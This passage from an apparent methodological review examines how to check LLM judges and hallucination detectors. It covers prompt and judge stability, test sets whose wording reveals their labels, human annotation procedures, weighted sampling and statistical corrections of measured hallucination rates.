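Of the 138 labels, 49 (36%) flipped, but the experiment changed content as well as wording, so not every flip is a failure of wording invariance. For example, one original answer says that the River Yarra flows through Melbourne, the capital of the state of Victoria, while the reference is just "Melbourne". The prompt told the judge to flag anything the reference didn't support, so the judge was correct under that prompt both to flag the answer that mentioned Victoria and to accept the one that didn't. Many of the 45 flips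 from flagged to accepted may therefore be proper responses to a change of meaning, made by a judge that had been given the wrong criterion for measuring factual correctness.

The deletions also made the answers much shorter, so the experiment can't separate the effect of unsupported claims from that of length. An evaluator could separate them by adding a third version that repeats the short answer until it is as long as the original. Length would be responsible if the judge flagged this version as often as the original, and the unsupported claims would be responsible if the judge flagged it only as often as the short answer.

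It is also unclear why the judge still flagged 32 short answers. The people who checked the extracts compared only the final answer in each pair and were told to ignore any remaining added detail. Some extracts may therefore still contain claims that the reference doesn't support, and others may word the answer too differently from the reference for the judge to recognise it.

Every answer in the experiment was sound, so a judge that accepted everything would have had no false alarms before or after the deletions. A fuller experiment would also include hallucinated answers. Deleting the false date from "Canberra, founded in 1813" should change the label from hallucinated to sound under both criteria, while shortening a sentence that names Sydney as the capital should leave the label unchanged as hallucinated.

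The researchers had the judge relabel the original answers in the same run as the short ones, rather than reuse stored labels, so an update to the judge between runs couldn't have caused the difference.

### Paraphrase and copying in real summaries

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) looked for a similar weakness in text that nobody had edited to expose it. They tested five models that decide whether a document supports a claim. Two were OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the other three were smaller MiniCheck models trained for this task. The claims came from 11 human-labelled datasets of summaries, long answers and other text.

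The researchers measured how closely each claim followed the document's wording by the share of its adjacent word pairs that also occur in the document. Within each type of task, they sorted the claims into five groups, from least to most overlap. All five methods rejected supported claims more often when overlap was low, so they tended to penalise heavy paraphrase. They also accepted more unsupported claims when overlap was high. In summaries and long answers, the methods caught only about half of the unsupported claims in the group with the most overlap.

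Those unsupported claims resemble the minimal edits in a paired test, since they take most of their wording from the source and get a small part wrong. The models caught only half of them, which suggests poor meaning sensitivity, and rejected supported paraphrases, which suggests poor invariance. But the claims in the different groups differ in more than wording. A claim that shares few words with its document may be harder to check however it is phrased, because it may be an inference or combine several facts. Rewriting the same claims in words closer to the document's would show how much of the effect is due to wording. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

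A second experiment in the same paper is better controlled. Some methods can't process a long document at once, so they split it into pieces, check the claim against each piece and accept it if any piece supports it. Godbole and Jia ran one of the MiniCheck models on whole documents and again on pieces of about 500 tokens, using the same claims. On long documents, the model accepted claims 6% less often on average when the documents were split.

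The drop was concentrated where one would expect. Let o(d, c) be the share of claim c's word pairs found in document d, and let d₁, d₂ and so on be the pieces. The researchers computed

o(d, c) − max_k o(d_k, c),

which is above zero if no single piece contains all the overlapping pairs. For such claims, more than 10% of labels changed from supported to unsupported on 8 of 11 datasets, while fewer than 5% changed the other way. Nothing about the claim or the evidence had changed except how the model received the document. An evaluator who checks long answers against long sources should therefore test the label source with the document split in different places.

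### Rewording the judge's prompt

Valjakka and colleagues provide a controlled test of prompt wording. Their comparison of short and structured prompts, made to isolate the effect of the criterion, also records how many of GPT-5-mini's 900 labels changed between prompts. Together with the published error counts, this gives the number of changes that moved a label towards the human annotator's and away from it:

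| Change to the prompt | Labels changed | Became right | Became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure added, factual correctness kept | 4.3% | 25 | 14 |
| Structure added, faithfulness kept | 9.9% | 18 | 71 |
| Criterion changed to factual correctness, short prompts | 29.6% | 209 | 57 |
| Criterion changed to factual correctness, structured prompts | 34.2% | 262 | 46 |

Changing the criterion changed several times as many labels as restructuring the prompt did, as it should. The 4.3% is encouraging for this judge's stability, but it still represents 39 changed labels. The net improvement was only 11 because gains and losses partly cancelled. Two prompts can therefore give almost the same kappa while disagreeing about which answers are hallucinated.

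Some of those 39 changes may not be due to the prompt. The study ran the structured factual-correctness prompt twice on the same answers, and the difference in error counts shows that at least 10 of the 900 labels changed between runs. The true number could be much higher, since opposite changes cancel in the counts. Without the labels for each answer from both runs, we can't tell how much of the 4.3% is beyond this variation between runs.

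Smaller judges can be less stable. When the factual-correctness prompt was extended, the share of answers that Qwen2.5-7B judged to be hallucinated rose from 41.6% to 52.2%, while its kappa with the annotator changed by less than 0.05 on each generator's answers. GPT-5.4's rate rose only from 47.8% to 48.6%, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 44.1% to 45.3%. The annotator's rate was 44.6%. The extended prompt added a rule for references such as "unknown", so it wasn't a pure paraphrase, but all three judges were given the same text. With Qwen as the judge, editing the instructions could raise a generator's measured hallucination rate by ten points even if its answers stayed the same.

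### Why simple rule checks aren't enough

Evaluators often try a new judge prompt on a few invented cases. All seven judges tested by Valjakka and colleagues got these six right under the factual-correctness prompt:

- an exact correct answer;
- a correct answer with a true detail added;
- a correct answer with a false detail added;
- a wrong answer with an invented detail;
- an answer that simply conflicts with the reference;
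- a refusal.

With the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 mislabeled 12% of the 900 real answers and Llama-3-8B mislabeled 32%, so the check didn't distinguish the best judge from the worst.

Six cases are too few to estimate a judge's error rate well. A judge that mislabels 32% of answers would still have about a 10% chance (0.68⁶) of labelling six typical answers correctly. The larger problem is that the six cases weren't typical, since many real answers were long and mixed several claims with the one that mattered.

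The check is still worth running, because a judge that fails it has probably misunderstood the instructions. A better test of sensitivity would start from real answers from the generator under study and change one detail in each, such as a date, so that the judge has to find the error in the middle of a paragraph.

### Replacing the judge

A judge may also change while its prompt stays the same. Companies update and withdraw models, and Valjakka and colleagues warn that results can vary with the provider's model version and with random seeds. Either could explain why GPT-5-mini's labels differed between their two runs.

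Two judges can have similar overall accuracy and still flag different claims, so they aren't necessarily interchangeable. Godbole and Jia compared methods by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 76.2% and the largest MiniCheck model 77.4%. But the number of claims both flagged, divided by the number that either flagged, was below 50% on 5 of 14 datasets and below 65% on 9. If two judges each flag 30 of 100 claims and agree on 20 of them, the ratio is 20/40, or 50%. Replacing one judge with the other would then change 20 labels but leave the hallucination rate at 30%.

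The measured rate of unsupported claims can also change with the choice of judge. On one set of summaries of media interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated this rate by 12.3 percentage points and one of the smaller MiniCheck models overestimated it by 11.2, although their balanced accuracy was the same. Switching a benchmark from the first to the second would have made its generators look more than 23 points worse, even if they had not changed.

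An evaluator can reduce this risk by using a dated version of the judge, as Godbole and Jia did for the OpenAI models, and storing every label with the prompt. The evaluator can also keep a fixed set of answers, paraphrases and truth-changing edits, and have the judge relabel it periodically. If the flip rates shift, or more labels change than between two runs on the same day, the judge has changed. When a version is withdrawn, the new judge should relabel the old answers too, so that the same judge scores both last year's generator and this year's.

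## Test sets whose wording gives the answer away

A test set can have correct labels and still be useless for comparing detectors. If its hallucinated answers differ in style from the others, a detector can learn the style and score well without checking any facts. The risk is greatest when someone produced the hallucinated answers on purpose.

### Hallucinations written to order

Natural hallucinations are slow to collect because people have to read many answers to find the wrong ones. *HaluEval* (2023) avoided much of this work by prompting ChatGPT to write the false answers. Each item in its question-answering part contains a source passage, a question, a right answer and a false one.

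The right answers come from HotpotQA, and the false ones come from a different source. Suppose the right answer to an item is "Canberra" and the false one is "Australia's capital is the coastal city of Sydney". If every pair were like this, a program could get a perfect score by flagging every answer longer than three words.

Asking a model for false answers doesn't guarantee correct labels either. Chen and colleagues point out that the model may write something true, and that the answers labeled correct may contain errors nobody looked for. An evaluator can avoid both problems by keeping HaluEval's questions and collecting new answers, as *CHORD* does. Its generators answer from the passage without access to the stored false answer.

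### Natural and prompted hallucinations compared

Chen and colleagues, who published their work at the ACL conference in July 2026, list seven requirements for a test set:

- hallucinations that arose naturally;
- test labels that people have verified;
- long source texts;
- training labels with realistic errors;
- both contradictions of the source and additions to it;
- answers from several generators;
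- questions from several subject areas.

The TRIVIA+ paper lists seven requirements for a test set and treats natural hallucinations and human-verified labels as essential. None of the 23 existing test sets it reviewed met all seven. TRIVIA+ does, but the paper drew its requirements from gaps in earlier work, which TRIVIA+ was built to fill.

They fine-tuned Mistral-7B as a classifier on each test set to show why natural hallucinations matter, and compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model used as a judge without fine-tuning. The share of hallucinated answers in RAGTruth's test split can be calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

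| Test set | Hallucinated | F1: judge / classifier | AUROC: judge / classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (prompted) | 50% | 0.825 / 0.996 | 0.815 / 0.999 |
| RAGTruth (natural) | 18% | 0.617 / 0.671 | 0.825 / 0.871 |
| TRIVIA+ (natural) | 35% | 0.694 / 0.663 | 0.766 / 0.777 |

The classifier's F1 is 99.6% on HaluEval and 66% to 67% on the natural sets (a caption in the paper gives 66% to 69%). Part of the drop occurs because F1 falls when hallucinations are rarer. If half the answers in every set were hallucinated and the classifier kept the same recall and true-negative rate, its F1 would be about 78% on RAGTruth and 75% on TRIVIA+, still far below 99.6%. The natural sets also have longer sources, and TRIVIA+ has only 3,224 answers compared with HaluEval's 20,000, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompting.

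The judge's AUROC was about the same on HaluEval as on RAGTruth, so HaluEval wasn't easier for a model that had only the text and its instructions. Training raised AUROC by 0.18 on HaluEval, compared with 0.05 on RAGTruth and 0.01 on TRIVIA+. HaluEval therefore seems to contain a pattern that a model can learn from examples, which may be a difference in style. Style may not explain the whole gap between the datasets, though, because SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with newly sampled ones and needs no training, also fell from an AUROC of 0.91 on HaluEval to between 0.58 and 0.59 on RAGTruth.

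### What TRIVIA+ contains

TRIVIA+ takes its questions and source texts from five existing sets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, MS MARCO (web searches), CovidQA (medical documents) and DROP (reasoning about paragraphs). Its answers come from Gemma-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and a commercial model that the researchers can't name for legal reasons. The source texts average 9,300 characters, compared with 1,300 in the question-answering part of RAGTruth, and the longest are about 94,000.

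Annotators labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. Supplementary sentences make no claim about the question. An answer counts as unfaithful if any of its sentences is labelled contradicted or not mentioned.

For a third of the data, two people labelled each sentence. Two more joined if they disagreed, and another two if there was still no clear majority. For the rest, the researchers dropped the least reliable labellers and used three people per answer. Agreement was still moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers) of 0.46.

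### What happens when the labels are wrong

Chen and colleagues also supply faulty labels for TRIVIA+ so that others can study their effect. One set comes from a judge, apparently the same one as in the table, which matched the human labels on 74.9% of answers. The researchers scored the other detectors against these labels:

| Detector | Accuracy on human labels | Accuracy on the judge's labels |
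|---|---|---|
| Same judge, three examples added to its prompt | 73.8% | 93.0% |
| Same judge, automatically improved prompt | 71.8% | 91.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT, using Claude | 75.7% | 74.7% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 72.7% | 68.5% |

The judge's labels greatly favoured variants of the judge. SelfCheckGPT, the most accurate of the four on human labels, dropped to third.

Faulty training labels did less damage. The classifier's F1 on human-verified test labels fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, and bad examples hardly affected simpler changes to the judge's prompt. In their introduction, the researchers say that random errors don't hinder detection significantly but errors that depend on the answer, such as a careless annotator's, do. In their results section, however, they report no significant difference between the two, and the scores support this. With only 645 test answers, a drop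 of two or three points could be partly due to chance.

### Selecting questions by word overlap

Annotating randomly chosen answers would have found few hallucinations relative to the cost. The researchers therefore first ran the questions through the commercial model and kept those where its answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1 against the reference. People still labeled the answers, so ROUGE's mistakes did not become label errors. But the filter determined which answers they saw, which can reintroduce a lexical bias in another form.

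If an answer of n words contains the whole k-word reference, it passes the filter only when

2k/(n + k) < 0.1, or n > 19k.

If the reference is one word, a correct answer that includes that word must therefore have at least 20 words, but a wrong answer that shares no words with the reference can be any length. Short answers among those selected from the commercial model should thus be wrong unusually often. This would reward a detector for flagging short answers, whereas ROUGE labels have the opposite bias.

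The filter also removes errors that resemble the reference, such as "the Battle of Naseby" for "the Battle of Hastings". A test of detectors should include these small substitutions.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may leave too few such errors. They argue that it doesn't make detection easier, because the AUROCs of three detectors differed by at most 0.05 between answers with ROUGE scores below 0.01 and those with scores between 0.01 and 0.1. But both groups are below the cut-off, so this comparison can't show how detectors perform on the answers the filter excluded. Overlap was related to the labels even within this narrow range. In the lower group, 37% of the answers were hallucinated, compared with 20% in the upper group. Labelling a random sample of excluded answers would be a better check.

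Selection also makes hallucination rates hard to interpret. *HalluLens* (2025) describes a similar step in HaluEval 2.0, whose makers kept the questions on which models were most likely to hallucinate. Rates from either set probably overstate how often the same models hallucinate in ordinary use.

TRIVIA+ has another giveaway, unrelated to ROUGE. Half the answers to DROP questions are unfaithful, compared with 14.4% for CovidQA. According to the published counts, ranking answers only by question set gives an AUROC of 0.66, and ranking them only by generator gives 0.62. The classifier's AUROC of 0.777 looks less impressive beside these figures, because the classifier could have learned to recognise DROP questions. Computing AUROC within each question set would remove this advantage.

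### A text baseline that needs checking

In the May preprint *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue that much of the reported progress in hallucination detection comes from test sets that give the answer away. They tested 22 methods on six test sets using Llama-3.3-70B, and repeated a few of the tests on 11 other open models. They say the prompt contains both the right and the false answer in four of the sets, including HaluEval. A baseline that only compares texts reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. They report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, where the prompt doesn't contain a right answer.

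The baseline's formula is

s = cos(tfidf(r_hal), tfidf(r_ref)),

where r_hal is the hallucinated answer and r_ref the reference. TF-IDF turns a text into a vector of word counts that gives rare words more weight. The formula produces one number for a pair of answers, but AUROC needs a score for each answer. If both answers in a pair get the same s, the hallucinated and sound groups have identical scores and AUROC is exactly 0.5. The researchers must have used some further rule to reach 0.98, and they don't state it.

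They may have compared each answer with the reference. Every right answer would then score 1, because it is the reference, and nearly every false one would score less. The AUROC would be almost perfect on any set of such pairs, even if both answers had the same style. The 0.98 therefore doesn't show that HaluEval's wording reveals its labels. Chen and colleagues' classifier is better evidence, since it had to learn the pattern from other examples.

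Another of their experiments doesn't depend on the baseline. They tested their own detector, DRIFT, a probe of how hidden states change between layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval's stored answers and 0.62 on newly generated ones. This supports their general argument, though they don't explain how they labelled the new answers.

The claim about RAGTruth is too strong. The paper that makes it reports 0.39 for one method and 0.78 for another, which is based on how much hidden states vary across ten samples. Chen and colleagues obtained 0.871 with their classifier and 0.825 with their judge, so the errors in RAGTruth are detectable.

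Part of the difference may arise because the methods examined the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B, while six older models wrote RAGTruth's answers. Chen and colleagues' tests of ReDeEP, a detector that also uses internal states, give some support for this. With Llama-2-13B, ReDeEP scored 0.798 on that model's own answers and 0.727 on answers from all six models. With Llama-2-7B, the gap was only 0.01.

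Hussain and Kantarcioglu also report a success on HaluBench, where DRIFT and an older probe, SAPLMA, both reached 0.91. They describe HaluBench as freely generated answers labelled by an automatic judge. *Hybrid Retrieval for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2025) instead describes it as a combination of six existing sets, including HaluEval and RAGTruth, labelled by comparing answers with those sets' correct ones. HaluBench's makers also created hallucinations by changing the meaning of model answers, so it contains the kind of material that Hussain and Kantarcioglu reject elsewhere.

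The text baseline scored 0.77 on HaluBench, but a diagram in the paper shows it at about 0.50 on freely generated sets. This suggests that the wording gives away some of HaluBench's answers. A DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.725 on HaluBench but only 0.507 on RAGTruth, as we would expect if HaluEval and HaluBench share a giveaway. Some of the 0.91 may reflect real detection, but this experiment can't show how much.

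### Hallucinations from real conversations

Researchers usually choose the questions, even when hallucinations arise naturally. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) instead started from a million conversations that people had with 25 models in 2023. Their test set, AuthenHallu, contains 400 English conversations of two exchanges each. They grouped conversations by topic and took those nearest the centre of each group, so unusual requests are probably under-represented. They also left out groups that were mainly about stories or code.

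Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 replies (31.4%). Three people labelled the first half and one person labelled the second. They counted replies that didn't address the request as well as factual errors, so a reply that described amphetamines to a user who had asked how to make them was labelled a hallucination. Only 157 replies (19.6%) conflicted with facts. These rates come from models that are now old.

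Six open models did poorly as detectors when not trained for the task. The best, Qwen-3-32B, had an F1 of 64%, compared with 48% for flagging every reply. Majority votes among several models did no better than Qwen alone.

AuthenHallu uses real conversations, which give a more realistic picture of what users ask, but it still contains giveaways. On mathematical questions, 60% of replies were hallucinated, so a detector could beat chance by recognising arithmetic. Testers therefore need the same controls as with any other set.

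### Controls to run

A text-only baseline measures how well wording alone predicts an answer's label. An evaluator can train a simple classifier on the words of each answer, without the question, source or reference. All answers to the same question should be kept together in either the training set or the test set, so that the classifier can't recognise a test question from training. An AUROC near 0.5 suggests that the wording reveals little about the label, though a stronger classifier might still find a pattern.

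A high AUROC doesn't prove that the test set is faulty, since answers full of dates may really be wrong more often. The evaluator should then measure what the detector adds to the baseline, as with length-only baselines, and do the same for the question set and generator.

Shuffled labels can reveal other problems, but it matters which labels the evaluator shuffles. Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled the test labels 30 times and found average AUROCs near 0.5. Almost any detector would pass this check, including one that only recognises style, because shuffling also breaks the link between style and label. The procedure shows how much AUROC varies by chance, but it can't rule out a giveaway. Two variations are more informative:

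- **Shuffle the training labels**, repeat the whole procedure and test on the real labels. AUROC should average 0.5. A higher average means that information from the test set has leaked into the procedure. For example, if the tester reverses a detector's scores whenever that helps, pure guessing averages about 0.55 on 100 answers of which a third are hallucinated.
- **Shuffle the test labels among similar answers**, such as those of equal length from the same question set and generator. This preserves the link between these features and the labels. If the detector's real AUROC is no higher than its AUROCs after shuffling, there is no evidence that it detects anything else.

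In the invented set of "Canberra" and "Sydney" answers, all the long answers are hallucinated and none of the short ones are. Answers of equal length therefore share the same label, so shuffling labels among them changes nothing. The program that counts words keeps its perfect score after every shuffle and so fails the test.

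## Making human labels and using them to check a judge

Checking a label source means comparing it with human labels, so mistakes in the human labels limit what the comparison can show. People also can't label every answer in a large test. An evaluator therefore needs a careful labelling procedure and statistical methods that get as much information as possible from a few hundred labels.

### Instructions and evidence

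Valjakka and colleagues instructed their annotators in writing to pick out the specific claims in an answer before comparing them with the reference and, if necessary, outside sources. Listing the claims first probably helps, because an annotator who has already seen a two-word reference may check only the part of the answer it covers.

The study did not record how often annotators used outside sources, so nobody can tell how many labels depend on the reference alone. An evaluator can avoid this by having annotators save the page they used to judge each claim, with the date. These records also make later disputes quicker to resolve and show which labels may be out of date.

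Annotators should not see each other's labels, the judge's label or the detector's score while they work, because they may defer to them and make agreement look better than it is. Chen and colleagues also want test makers to report how many annotators they used, how much expertise the annotators had and how often they disagreed.

### What disagreement reveals

Two people labelled 300 of the answers in Valjakka and colleagues' study and disagreed on 29. Suppose each person mislabels a share e of the answers, independently of the other. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

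2e(1 − e) = 29/300, which gives e ≈ 0.05.

Each person would then be wrong on about 15 of the 300 answers. A third person would need to label only the 29 disputed answers, because two matching votes already decide the other 271. If the third person were equally accurate, the majority label would be wrong with probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or about 0.7%. This estimate is optimistic because people who search the web can be misled by the same page.

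A majority vote works well when annotators disagree because of carelessness, for example because one overlooked a date, but badly when the answer is ambiguous. Suppose an answer says that a bridge is near the old town, and the map shows a distance of two kilometres. Two careful annotators can disagree about whether that is "near", and a third vote would only hide the ambiguity.

When two annotators disagree, an evaluator can show each the other's evidence to tell carelessness from ambiguity. If one immediately changes their label, the original was probably a slip. If both keep their labels, the criterion doesn't settle the case. Having annotators relabel some answers a few weeks later, or mixing in answers whose labels are certain, also helps to identify careless annotators. General carelessness would lower agreement on every question set. Valjakka and colleagues found lower agreement on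 TruthfulQA than on HotpotQA, which suggests that answers about common misconceptions are harder to label or more ambiguous, although the samples were small.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) corrected the wrong labels in existing test sets and moved the ambiguous examples into a separate set, GrayFacts. The researchers then compared ten fact verifiers, models that check a statement against evidence, before and after this cleaning. Four verifiers with similar scores changed rank. On GrayFacts, the small Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than o1, a generally much more capable model. Rankings on ambiguous items are hard to trust, so an evaluator should report results on those items separately. Deleting the items would make the test easier than real use.

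### Errors in published labels

RAGTruth is one of the most widely used sets with human labels, and *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* compares its labels with a refined version. The two versions differ in 1,546 cases. In 676 of these, the original annotators had marked no hallucination and the refined version marks at least one. The refined version adds 3,540 marked passages in the changed cases:

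| Type of added passage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation that the source doesn't support | 1,367 | 38.6% |
| Numerical or logical inconsistency | 900 | 25.4% |
| Inference stated as fact | 621 | 17.5% |
| Use of prior knowledge instead of the source | 286 | 8.1% |
| Other | 366 | 10.3% |

If all 676 contain hallucinations, a detector that correctly flagged them would have been marked wrong 676 times under the original labels. But the changed labels aren't necessarily corrections. A wrong number is clearly an error, while generalisations and inferences leave more room for judgement. One answer called a country a "common route" for people travelling to join an organisation, which goes further than its source, but some annotators would accept it as a fair summary. Counting the true errors would require people to compare the two versions without knowing which was which.

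*LEMON* (2026) reports a much smaller audit. The researchers used Qwen2.5-32B to add RAGTruth-style labels to answers from three more generators. They then checked the first ten test examples for each generator on each of three tasks, a total of 90 examples with 220 flagged passages. They concluded that the labels were accurate enough for training and that most errors were harmless. Ten examples are too few to reliably detect a weakness on one task for one generator, since a judge that mislabels 10% of examples would still get all ten right 35% of the time. The first ten may also be unrepresentative if the file is ordered.

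### Whether a judge can beat the annotators

A judge with a search tool could plausibly be more accurate than the people it is compared with, because it doesn't get tired and can look up every date in a long answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that even very attentive annotators can miss small errors in answers based on long sources. If the additions to RAGTruth are mostly right, they show how often this happens.

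But the judge may have learned the same misconception as the generator, and a search can return a page that repeats it. People also decide what the criterion means in unclear cases, so a judge that interprets "near" more strictly than they do isn't more accurate.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) examines a procedure in which a model assesses the answers first and people adjudicate. This can bring overlooked errors to their attention, but a person who reads a fluent explanation before checking may accept it too easily. To find out whether the judge or the annotator is more accurate, an evaluator should

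- collect both sets of labels independently;
- give every disputed answer to new experts, with the evidence but without saying who chose which label;
- count how often the experts side with each.

Experts need to review only the disputed answers to compare the judge's accuracy with the annotator's, because where their labels match, both are right or both are wrong. With the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5.4's labels differed from the annotator's on 123 of Valjakka and colleagues' 900 answers. The experts would have to agree with GPT-5.4 on at least 73 of those 123 to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that it was more accurate than the annotator.

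The published figures suggest that GPT-5.4 would fall short. If the annotator is wrong on 5% of answers and GPT-5.4's errors are independent of the annotator's, a disagreement rate of 13.7% implies that GPT-5.4 is wrong on nearly 10%. The experts would then side with GPT-5.4 in about 41 of the 123 disputes. This estimate depends on the errors being independent, and a judge with search might do better.

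### Which answers people should label

The simplest plan is to label a random sample, in which every answer has the same chance of selection. If hallucinations are rare, though, labellers spend most of their time on answers that contain none. An evaluator can instead select more of the answers that a judge flagged or that two judges disagreed on. This distorts the results unless the evaluator weights each labelled answer by 1 divided by its chance of selection.

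Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 answers, and people label 200 flagged answers and 200 accepted ones:

| Judge's label | Answers | People labelled | Hallucinated among these | Weight | Estimated hallucinated in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 1,000 | 200 | 160 | 5 | 800 |
| Sound | 9,000 | 200 | 6 | 45 | 270 |

Without weights, the hallucination rate appears to be 166/400 (41.5%) and the judge's recall 160/166 (0.96). With weights, the rate is 1,070/10,000 (10.7%) and recall is 800/1,070 (0.75). The judge misses a quarter of all hallucinations, but the unweighted estimate understates this because the sample contains so few of the accepted answers.

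The weighted recall is still imprecise because each of the six misses represents 45 answers. The 95% interval for 6 out of 200 is about 1.1% to 6.4%, so the judge could have missed anywhere from 100 to 580 hallucinations, and its recall could be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.89. An evaluator who mainly wants to know recall should have people label more of the accepted answers.

An evaluator can also use weights when computing a detector's AUROC. Each pair of one hallucinated and one sound answer then counts in proportion to the product of their weights.

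Weighting cannot correct for answers that had no chance of selection. Chen and colleagues chose questions with a word-overlap filter, which gave the rejected questions no chance. If they had kept even 5% of the rejected questions, chosen at random, they could have corrected for the filter by giving each one a weight of 20.

### How many answers people should label

Suppose a judge catches 90 of 100 hallucinated answers. Its measured recall is 0.90, with a 95% margin of approximately

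1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 100) = 0.059.

True recall could thus be anywhere from about 0.84 to 0.96. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers.

The 100 in this formula counts only hallucinated answers. If half the answers are hallucinated, people have to label about 200 random answers to find 100. At a hallucination rate of 10% they need to label about 1,000, and at 2% about 5,000, which makes targeted sampling attractive. The estimate of the true-negative rate likewise depends on the number of sound answers.

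The formula is too optimistic if the sample contains several answers to the same question, because a confusing question or a bad reference can affect all of them. Valjakka and colleagues handled this by resampling whole questions, keeping the answers from all three generators together.

### The alternative annotator test

A judge can be useful without agreeing perfectly with people, but it is hard to say how much agreement is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the judge with individual annotators. It recommends at least three annotators and 50 to 100 examples.

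The evaluator leaves out one annotator at a time. For each answer, the evaluator measures how well the judge's label agrees with the remaining annotators' labels, and how well the excluded annotator's label does. Let

ρ_judge = the share of answers on which the judge agrees with the others at least as well as the excluded annotator;

ρ_human = the share on which the excluded annotator agrees with them at least as well as the judge.

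Ties count towards both. The judge gets an allowance ε because it is much cheaper than a human annotator. It beats the excluded annotator if a t-test shows that ρ_judge is greater than ρ_human − ε. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators after a correction for multiple tests.

Suppose that, out of 100 answers, the excluded annotator agrees better with the others on 10, the judge does on 6, and they tie on 84. Then ρ_judge is 0.90 and ρ_human is 0.94. The difference is 0.04 and its standard error is also 0.04, so

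t = (0.04 − ε)/0.04.

The judge clearly beats this annotator with ε = 0.2 (t = −4) but not with ε = 0.1 (t = −1.5). Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because expert time costs more.

The expert setting is lenient for hallucination labels. If three experts each mislabel 5% of answers and a judge mislabels 15%, all independently, the expected difference between ρ_human and ρ_judge is only 0.09, because most answers are ties. With ε = 0.2, this judge would usually pass on 100 answers despite making three times as many errors as each expert. An evaluator who needs accurate labels should use a smaller ε and also report the judge's recall and true-negative rate.

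The test also can't show that a judge is more accurate than people. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels like these, the best possible judge under the test always matches the majority. If most annotators share a misconception, a judge that gets the fact right scores lower than they do on that answer.

Their experiments covered ten datasets and six models from 2024. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Success also varied within datasets. On SummEval, a set of rated summaries, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for fluency and for consistency, the aspect closest to faithfulness.

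The test requires the same people to label all the examples, which large projects rarely manage. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its program repeatedly resamples the items and draws at least three human labels for each. It computes how well these labels agree, then replaces one at random with the judge's and computes agreement again. By default, the judge passes if the replacement reliably increases disagreement by less than 10%. If human agreement is 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.20, so agreement may fall by up to 0.02, to 0.78. If human agreement is 0.46, it may fall by up to 0.054.

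Omar and colleagues tested 18 judges on 20 datasets. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each judge. In many of the successful cases, the judge's labels raised agreement, so the judge follows the annotators' shared view more consistently than a typical annotator does, though that view could still be wrong.

Valjakka and colleagues had at most two human labels per answer, which is too few for either test. Collecting a third label for 100 of the answers that two people had already labelled would be enough to try them.

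### Correcting the hallucination rate

Even a good judge usually gives a biased estimate of the hallucination rate. An evaluator who has measured the judge's recall and true-negative rate can correct the bias with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a short derivation, which works as follows when "hallucinated" is the positive class.

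Let h be the true hallucination rate, r the judge's recall and t its true-negative rate. The judge flags a share r of the hallucinated answers and a share 1 − t of the sound ones, so the observed rate is

o = h·r + (1 − h)(1 − t) = h(r + t − 1) + (1 − t).

Solving for h gives

**true rate = (observed rate + true-negative rate − 1) / (recall + true-negative rate − 1).**

The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge, so the formula changes nothing, and 0 for a judge that guesses, so the formula gives no answer. In between, a small denominator magnifies every error in the measured rates.

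*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction and gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's measured error rates. It also shows that the correction stays valid when the hallucination rate differs between the new data and the human-labelled data, as long as the judge's recall and true-negative rate are the same in both.

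This seems to offer a large saving, because people could measure the judge's errors on one generator and evaluators could correct its results for every other. Valjakka and colleagues' counts for GPT-5.4 with the factual-correctness prompt make it possible to try. On Llama-3-8B's answers, the judge caught 121 of 134 hallucinations and accepted 146 of 166 sound answers. Its recall was therefore 0.903 and its true-negative rate 0.880. It flagged 176 of Mistral-7B's 300 answers, or 58.7%, so

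(0.587 + 0.880 − 1) / (0.903 + 0.880 − 1) = 0.596.

The corrected rate is 59.6%, but the annotator found hallucinations in 51.0% of these answers. The correction moved the estimate further from the human figure. Repeating the calculation for Gemma-2-9B gives a similar result:

| Generator | Human labels | Judge, uncorrected | Corrected with Llama's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 47.0% | 44.7% |
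| Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 58.7% | 59.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.0% | 37.7% | 32.7% |

The perfect result for Llama is guaranteed, because the error rates come from the same answers. The others failed because the judge made different errors on each generator's answers:

| Generator | Recall | True-negative rate | Sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.903 | 0.880 | 0.78 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.889 | 0.728 | 0.62 |
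| Gemma-2-9B | 0.851 | 0.914 | 0.76 |

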